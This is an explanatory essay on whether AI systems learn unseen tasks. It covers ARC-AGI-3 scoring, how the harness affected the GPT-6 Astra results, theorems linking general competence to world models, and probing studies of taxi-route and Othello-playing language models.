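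The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They compared the length of a program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate programs, and treated the games as too similar if the single program was at least 50% shorter. This lenient rule excludes little except near-duplicates, because even for two copies of the same game, the single program would be only about 50% shorter. The designers were stricter about luck, requiring that a player making random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

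About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, although not everyone who tried a game finished it. According to the figures in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

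### Scoring by number of actions

A system gets credit for finishing a level and more credit for doing so in few actions, which penalises it for trying everything until something works. If the human reference is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, then the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a human reference of 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that takes fewer than 10 can score at most 115% on the level. Later levels count for more, and the sixth counts six times as much as the first. A system that fails only the last level of a six-level game can therefore score at most 15/21, or 71%, for that game.

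ARC Prize initially used the person with the second-fewest actions on each level as its human reference, but found that this gave too much weight to luck. It now ranks everyone who finished the level and takes the upper median, which is the middle person, or whichever of the middle two used more actions if the number of finishers is even. With four or five finishers, that is third place. In its later analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize describes the reference as the median action count among people who finished. The two definitions differ only when the number of finishers is even, and the upper median is then slightly easier for the AI system to match.

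Both references leave out people who never finished the level. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose a measure that would produce it. The accusation seems too strong, since ARC Prize published its rules and its data on the public games. But the commenter is right that 100% describes a typical successful player, not a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. That is a better figure for comparing a system with ordinary people.

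### From below 1% to 62.7%

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The companies' next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what ARC Prize staff found in 160 recordings of the two models playing unfamiliar games. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 learned that one key turned a bucket and another applied the paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

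Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required it to push things and match shapes, and it never recovered. A tester who stopped after one level would have recorded a success on an unseen task and missed the model's misunderstanding.

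Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same minimal conditions and 99.9% with more help remembering what it had done.

### What the harness changed

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple puzzle games. Much of the problem was the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but it had to rely on those notes to work out why it had made each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

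OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletion of old moves with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings like these because they were not developed for the test and anyone can use them. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

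ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and Astra has to choose which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve private reasoning and compact long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000. Astra scored 98.6% at a higher reasoning setting, but the difference from 99.9% probably means little because ARC Prize reports single runs.

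Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. Preserved reasoning can't explain much of that gap if there was little or no reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game probably helped. Oddly, Astra scored only 17.5% in the Standard harness with reasoning set to "low", perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

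The right figure depends on the question. Comparing Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is the right way to measure progress since July, because both scores come from the minimal harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead. But 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, and the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with the minimal harness. That is reasonable to ask of an AGI, but the minimal harness tests note-taking as well as learning.

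Even 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from the public games and Astra's from the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

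Han and colleagues measured how the harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on the 25 public games. They added to the harness one step at a time and left the model unchanged.

| Harness, with each row adding to the one above | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, which shows the screen as rows of numbers | 13.3% |
| Shows the screen as a picture | 47.3% |
| Allows more actions and more time | 51.7% |
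| Keeps one continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Adds two files for notes and advice to build a compact model of the game | 70.1% |
| Stores every earlier screen for the model to look up and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Gives exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% |

The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps. Switching from rows of numbers to pictures added 34 points at the start, but when Han and colleagues switched back in the finished harness, the model did about as well. They also warn that the public games could have been in the model's training data, because the model came out after the games did. Still, a model that scored 13% in one harness scored 99% in another, so a low score on unseen tasks can be a poor guide to what a model can learn.

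Still, a harness can be unfair if it contains the answers. ARC Prize built one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness can also give an unfair advantage by accident, in less obvious ways. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Han and colleagues partly answer this concern, since nearly the same harness also helped on three other benchmarks.

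### How Astra played

At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the best models work out the rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need to explore more.

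Because the score counts only actions, a player can spend an hour considering each move without losing any points. Astra's near-perfect run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score also ignores everything that happened before the test, which Chollet's definition includes. Astra clearly needs less experience of the game itself than most people who finish it, but we can't tell from the action counts whether it learns more efficiently once its training is included.

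In its notes, Astra developed its own shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game with coloured bars of adjustable length, it wrote a plan to extend one bar to 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. In another, it tracked the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 doing something similar earlier, translating games into algebra in July.

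ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on screen. These programs make up a world model of the game and are stronger evidence of understanding than the score alone, which a lucky misunderstanding could have raised, as with Opus 4.7's teleporting click. A tester could check whether Astra relies on its notes by secretly changing one rule in them and seeing whether its play changes to match.

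### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the AGI era, but ARC Prize disagreed. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are narrow. They share one format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal, whereas much of life has none of these features. ARC Prize says Astra "clears this bar" for working out rules and reaching goals without instructions. It is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI systems that improve themselves.

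ARC Prize accepts that its target moves as AI improves, since it designs each test to measure what people can still do and AI can't. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that no single test in the series can show that AGI has arrived. The narrowness of the test is a better argument against calling Astra AGI. Astra has shown that it can learn new games of this kind, which is much more than the CoinRun agents did with new levels of one game, but much less than being able to learn any human skill.

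Astra may also have been trained on games similar to those in the test. Procgen showed that agents can cope with new levels after training on thousands of similar ones, and a company could generate thousands of puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 style. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's own numbering of colours although nobody had given it the numbering. If Astra's training included many such games, the private games would have been closer to its training than they appear, though it would still have had to discover the rules of each one for itself.

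Models from other companies soon scored nearly as high. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November it added 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list doesn't include the harness used, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%.

Smaller models are far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its harness may partly explain the low score. Even so, a system can do very well on one large set of unseen puzzles and fail almost completely on another from the same designers.

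### Do new video games still defeat AI?

Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI still can't pick up a new game and learn it, as any keen gamer can. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that for a language model facing an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure". NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts at the game they practised, but can fail if objects are moved or colours are changed. Language models learn mostly from text and have little experience of acting and seeing what happens. When they do succeed, they often rely on software built for the particular game.

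The claim about almost certain failure was fair when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but it is now out of date. Astra scored 62.7% on games it had not seen, using a harness that contained no information about them. Models have also improved on games from outside ARC Prize. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than Astra, on 34 browser games from the GameWorld benchmark and ten from *AI Gamestore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026). With the VISTA harness, it did better than novice players on GameWorld and beat the human median on AI Gamestore. These games came with descriptions and a list of controls, and some may have been in the training data, so they are weaker tests of discovery than ARC-AGI-3.

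The argument about reinforcement learning from scratch is stronger. Popular Science cites an agent that needed about four million keyboard actions, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually learn even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. Astra avoids this problem because it has already learned from an enormous amount of other material, much as a person has learned from years of ordinary life.

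Togelius and colleagues also propose a much harder test. A system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them, after no more playing time than a person needs. None of the results above comes close to meeting this standard. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ends. That is encouraging, but it is one success at a turn-based sequel to a well-known game, and OpenAI gives no count of failures.

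Many popular games also require skills that ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out, such as reacting quickly and making sense of a complicated scene. Han and colleagues made the scenes somewhat harder to interpret by redrawing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in 3D without changing the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.0% to 84.1%. It took 20,640 actions in the 3D games, compared with 17,135 for the human reference, which comes from people who played the 2D versions.

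## Does success at many goals require a model of the world?

GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that modelled the games it was playing, so anyone could read the rules it had inferred. Most AI systems leave no such record, so a tester can judge them only by their behaviour. Researchers have long disputed whether capable behaviour requires a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can act intelligently without storing a representation of its surroundings if it keeps sensing and reacting to them.

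Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, in a simplified setting, any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned what its actions do. Someone who sees only which action the agent chooses for each goal can estimate how likely each action is to have each effect.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

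The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. Each combination of a state, an action and a next state is a *transition*. If a robot turning a stuck bolt frees it in 60% of attempts, the transition from stuck to free has a probability of 0.6. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

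The conditions are that the agent always sees the whole state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A real workshop meets none of these exactly. A mechanic can't see inside a closed engine, tools wear out, and no one can undo a crack in a cylinder head.

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition of a goal with a maintenance robot that must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To fix the machine, the robot must take a set series of actions, each with the right result. Finding the engineer is a single sub-goal, which the robot can reach by any route. A *composite goal* like this one can be achieved through any one of several sequences of sub-goals. Its *depth*, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If the repair takes 12 steps, the depth is 12.

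A good robot should look for the engineer if the repair is delicate, and try the repair if the building is empty. The *failure rate*, $\delta$, limits how far the robot may fall short of the best possible robot. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, one with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60%. This measure doesn't penalise a robot for goals that no robot could achieve reliably.

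### How an either-or choice reveals a probability

Suppose a tester wants to know how likely the robot is to free the bolt, but the robot can't report an estimate. The tester gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then free the bolt *at most* $k$ times in 25 attempts, or press a red button and then free it *more than* $k$ times in 25 attempts. The robot tightens the bolt again after each success. Because it must press a button before the first attempt, its choice is a bet on which result is more likely.

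If the true probability is 0.6, the chance of at most 14 successes is 41%, and the chance of at most 15 is 58%. A perfect agent therefore presses red for every $k$ up to 14 and green from 15 onwards. The tester raises $k$ one step at a time until the agent switches to green, then divides 15 by 25 to get 0.6.

An imperfect agent can switch only slightly too early or too late. It can choose the worse option only when that option's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the better one, which happens only near the true value. In the example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 still has to switch at 15. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 could switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives estimates between 0.56 and 0.64.

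The same bet works for every other transition. Since the agent can always return to the starting state and try again, the best achievable chance of winning depends on nothing in the environment except the transition's probability. The tester recovers the whole model by repeating the bet for every state, action and next state.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Write $p$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ for the tester's estimate of it. For any depth greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

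$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt at the bolt counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching and turning it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so 25 attempts have a depth of 51. For a perfect agent and a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.10, at that depth and at most $\sqrt{0.5/5000}$, or 0.01, at a depth of 5,001, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times the depth.

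The agent doesn't have to be good if the goals are deep enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but with goals of depth 501, its choices would still be enough to estimate the same probability to within 0.10.

The formula overstates the error for very good agents. A perfect agent's switching point differs from the expected number of successes by at most one, so 25 attempts give an error of at most 0.04. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the bolt snaps once in every hundred turns, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, which is twice the probability of a snap. An agent could be perfect at goals of that depth, and we might still be unable to tell from its choices whether the bolt ever snaps.

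### How many goals the proof needs

Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents competent at every composite goal up to depth $n$. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The proof uses only one either-or goal per transition for each value of $k$, or 25 goals per transition at a depth of 51.

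Richens and colleagues tested their ideas in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It has $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ possible transitions, so at that depth the proof needs 25 goals per transition, or 50,000 in all. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001, which means 2,500 goals per transition, or five million in all. A tester could use a binary search to find the switching point, which takes about five questions per transition instead of 25. The agent would still have to be competent at all 25 goals, because nobody knows in advance which ones the tester will reach.

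These goals are also odd. Written out in full, a bet on 25 attempts lists every possible order of successes and failures, more than 33 million of them. Cifuentes proves that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough. For example, the agent might have to choose between one success and three failures in a row. The two are equally likely when the probability of success is about 0.32, so if a perfect agent prefers the single success, the probability must be at least that high. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the original bound.

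Even these simpler goals don't much resemble benchmark tasks. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also require an agent to learn a model, and they suggest looking for them. Until someone finds such a set made up of ordinary jobs, a high score on ordinary jobs doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### A test in a small environment

In the 20-state environment, each action could lead to at most five next states. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and then used a simplified version of the method to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices. At a goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Agents trained on more steps could also handle deeper goals. With $n$ defined as the greatest depth at which an agent's failure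 rate averaged no more than 4%, the error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound does.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked anyway, because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging because real systems also tend to do well at most tasks of a given kind and fail badly at a few.

Deeper questions helped far less than more training. For agents trained on 500 steps, going from depth 10 to depth 600 only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155, because questions can't recover what an agent hasn't learned. The agents trained on 10,000 steps had tried each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, so the method seems to have recovered nearly everything these agents had learned.

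However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can extract a model from behaviour alone. It is no evidence that agents built in other ways also have a model, so that claim rests only on the proof.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

A second theorem in the same paper shows that agents need no such model if all their goals concern only the next step. Suppose the robot has to free the bolt on its next move and has two spanners that work equally often. The two are equally good choices whether they work 10% of the time or 90%, so we can't infer that probability from the robot's choice. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work.

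This is one reason to be careful with tests in which someone breaks a job into steps. When a coach talked π0.7 through loading an air fryer, the coach did much of the planning. The robot's goals were not strictly immediate, since picking up a sweet potato still takes many small movements, but they were much shallower than the goal of loading the air fryer.

### Why a new engine is a harder case than a new goal

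So far only the goals have changed within a fixed environment, which is task generalisation. An unfamiliar engine also changes what some actions do, so it requires domain generalisation. Knowing the exact probabilities for the old engine isn't enough to determine which of those probabilities still hold for the new one.

Treating the type of engine as part of the state would not bring the new engine under the theorem. The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and nothing a mechanic does will turn a four-cylinder engine into a V6. It would also require the agent to be competent at goals involving the V6, which is what the test was meant to find out.

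In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a separate theorem about changed environments. Levine (2026) introduces it in *Math for AI Safety* with a thermostat that someone rewires to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat calls for more output, which makes the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to track what each mechanism does.

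Levine's second example is an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which one works better, and the tester varies the share of patients who have it. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients with the factor and 20% of those without it, while treatment B cures half of each group. The best policy is to switch from B to A once more than 3/7 of patients, or about 43%, have the factor. The share at which the agent actually switches gives the tester an equation that the agent's estimates of the cure rates must satisfy, and other changes to the environment supply more equations. The method is the same as in the bet on the bolt, except that the tester varies the environment instead of the goal.

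The theorem applies to almost all decision problems in which the agent's decisions affect its score but not the variables that the score depends on. Testers make a large family of changes to the problem, including some that hide part of what the agent observes, and tell the agent which change they have made. If the agent responds nearly optimally to every change, its responses determine an approximate causal model, including which variables affect others. If it responds perfectly, they determine the model exactly. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the variables that the score depends on.

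Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation. Their argument concerns two variables that change at the same moment, such as low oil pressure in an engine and the warning light on the dashboard. An agent that knows how likely the two are to appear together after each of its actions can plan for any goal involving that engine. If none of its actions affects only one of them, it never needs to know which causes the other. That changes if someone alters the environment by cutting the wire to the light. An agent that knows the pressure controls the light would still check the oil, while an agent that believes the reverse might conclude that the pressure was fine.

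Causal knowledge of this kind still has limits. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that even exact transition probabilities do not, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. One such question is whether a blown gasket would have survived if the mechanic had tightened the bolts in the right order.

### When the agent can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions for failure rates below one half. That limit makes sense, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options is always at least half as likely to succeed as one that picks the better option. It can therefore reach a failure rate of one half without knowing anything about the probabilities.

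The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds because Cifuentes still defines the goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. For the goals in the proof, the agent can make its opening bet and then move at random until it has made enough attempts, since it has no time limit. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing useful could be optimal without knowing how the world works.

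Nayebi avoids this difficulty by asking about future observations instead of hidden states. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation, such as the oil light going out after a repair. A single yes-or-no bet can't distinguish an agent that puts the chance at 60% from one that puts it at 90%, because both will bet yes. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between that bet and each of several lotteries with different known chances of winning. If a perfect agent faces ten evenly spaced lotteries for each prediction, the tester can recover its probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. For an agent with an average failure rate of 1%, the limit rises to 0.15.

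Nayebi's theorems also assume only that the agent does well on average over a stated distribution of goals, not at every goal. But how much the agent must know then depends on which goals are included. If none of them depends on whether a bolt has a left-hand or right-hand thread, an agent can succeed at all of them without representing the difference.

### When nobody says which rules apply

In the 2024 theorem, the agent knows what has changed, but an AI system facing an unfamiliar engine or an ARC-AGI-3 game has to find that out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two domains require incompatible actions in the same state, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different information in its memory in each domain when it reaches that state.

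They tested this in ForkWorld, a simple environment in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in half of the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because conflicting training from the normal and swapped controls often left them stuck at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88% of the time, and a simple agent given the current control setting always succeeded.

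Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, their predictions were no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor could have revealed the answer. Once the agents had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were 97 to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still no better than chance for the agent without it.

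A fair zero-shot test must therefore allow a harmless first mistake. Even an expert mechanic can't tell that an unmarked bolt has a left-hand thread until someone tries to turn it. The ForkWorld results also fit the ARC-AGI-3 scores, where Astra did much better when the harness kept a fuller record of what Astra had already tried.

### Models that are accurate only in places

Richens and colleagues point out that any failure rate below 1 gives an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that this rarely helps in practice. They consider agents that choose each action from the present state and the goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it fails more often. Small shortcomings can multiply over a long task, as they would in a 300-step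 engine rebuild.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their method checks whether the agent bets well on a transition and, if it does, guarantees that the model implied by the agent's choices is accurate there. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent found the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went round in circles when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper.

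For an engine, this would mean certifying the steps the rebuild depends on, such as timing the camshafts, and accepting that the system may know little about the rest. However, the tester must already know the true probability of each transition, or have a good estimate of it. That is possible in a simulator or a well-studied workshop, but much harder for a machine that is new to everyone.

### From the theorem to a real test

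The theorem assumes competence across a whole family of goals, which a tester never observes. A hundred bolts, each tight or loose, have about $10^{30}$ possible states, so nobody could test every goal in the proof on a real engine. Even for a single goal, measuring the failure rate takes repeated attempts and an estimate of how well the best possible agent would do. Nayebi's averages are easier to work with because a tester can estimate them from a random sample of goals, but how large the sample must be is a separate question.

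Recovering the model from the agent's behaviour also raises a sampling problem. The proof of the 2024 causal theorem relies on unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy, including the probability of each action when the agent chooses at random. A tester sees only one action at a time, and nobody has yet proved how many observations it would take to recover the causal model to a given accuracy. Levine lists one version of this problem as open.

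The rebuilt engine is therefore weak evidence for a world model under either theorem, because it is one success and both theorems require broad competence. Using them to infer a world model from that success would assume the broad competence the argument is meant to establish. The theorems much better support the claim that a system with proven broad competence has learned how its environment works.

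They also don't show how the system uses what it has learned. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent plans with it. Suppose a table listed the right first action for each of the 50,000 goals in the small environment. The tester could recover the transition probabilities from that table just as well as from an agent that reasons, although the table only matches goals to actions. Brooks could accept the theorem and still maintain that a robot never consults a representation of the world. Only mechanistic evidence from inside the system could settle whether it does.

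## Can a system pass unseen tasks without understanding them?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't show that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers writing out every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them all in an enormous table. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then types the next line of that conversation. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block wrote that the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in the replies would belong to the programmers.

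The usual reply is that no such table could exist. If a tester can choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table needs $1000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, entries, which is billions for every atom in the Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated in 2014 that the longest conversation such a machine could physically store is too short to count as a serious test. A real system that answers questions nobody prepared for must therefore compress, storing something much smaller than a list of answers and working the answers out from that.

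Block had accepted that his machine was probably impossible to build. He only needed it to be conceivable, because he claimed that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Testers only test real systems, so for them the reply does rule out the giant table. But the reply doesn't show that a system understands its tasks, because a system can compress the wrong thing.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It does almost perfectly on games nobody has ever played, even though it stores nothing about the board.

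Different mechanisms can also produce similar behaviour in realistic systems. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models, given a description of how one well-known experiment worked, could predict people's choices in it about as well as Centaur without being trained on that experiment. This weakens the case that Centaur works like a human mind, but it is not evidence that Centaur lacks understanding, since a system might understand something differently from people.

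### Good directions, with and without a map

Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random. Each model was given a starting point and a destination and had to produce the turns. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of the test pairs, none of which had appeared in training.

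The team then added detours, sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-journey model did much better, but a map the team reconstructed from its directions looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others had to pass over one another. Random errors couldn't explain this, because correct directions with errors added at the same rate produced a much better map.

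Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same models and found that the random-journey model has an accurate map after all. From this activity, they could tell which intersection the taxi had reached. They then altered the activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection near its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn suited the new position in more than half of the trials. The model therefore uses its map to choose turns.

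The model's mistakes come largely from losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long journey, if the destination is still far away, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every turn, the share of journeys with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate with frequent, deliberately awkward detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of position doesn't explain every failure.

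The shortest-route model is a different case.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance of a random detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |
| Intersections that researchers could reliably identify from internal activity | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Moves for which internal activity revealed the correct next intersection | 23.5% | 89.2% |

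The shortest-route model has some information about its location. Vafa and colleagues could work out its position in 91% of examples, although this is a more lenient measure than counting the intersections that researchers can identify at least 90% of the time. The model also represents the direction of its destination. It finds the shortest route almost every time, but it mostly lacks an accurate street map. The taxi models therefore show that a system can succeed on unseen tasks without the world model we would expect, and that strange mistakes don't prove a world model is missing.

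The shortest-route model was also trained on much less data, 120 million tokens (units of text) compared with 4.7 billion, and its data included no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. A tester who wants to know whether a system has a map should therefore consider what its training would have led it to learn.

### What Othello-GPT knows about the board

The best-known evidence for internal world models comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from randomly generated games, without including the rules or any images of the board. The researchers could still tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 2%. When they altered that activity to change the colour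 of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

They also tested for memorisation by training a model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. In games that began with the fourth, it predicted an illegal move only about 0.02% of the time. Researchers have since found internal models in networks that play chess or solve mazes, and Beckmann and colleagues used similar methods on the taxi models.

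In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found limits to what the Othello models had learned. A model trained on randomly generated games continued to play legal moves almost perfectly after detours, but one trained on championship games failed immediately, even though the two had seemed similar on earlier tests. As with the taxis, the model with more varied training learned more of the structure.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello models to reconstruct the whole board. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

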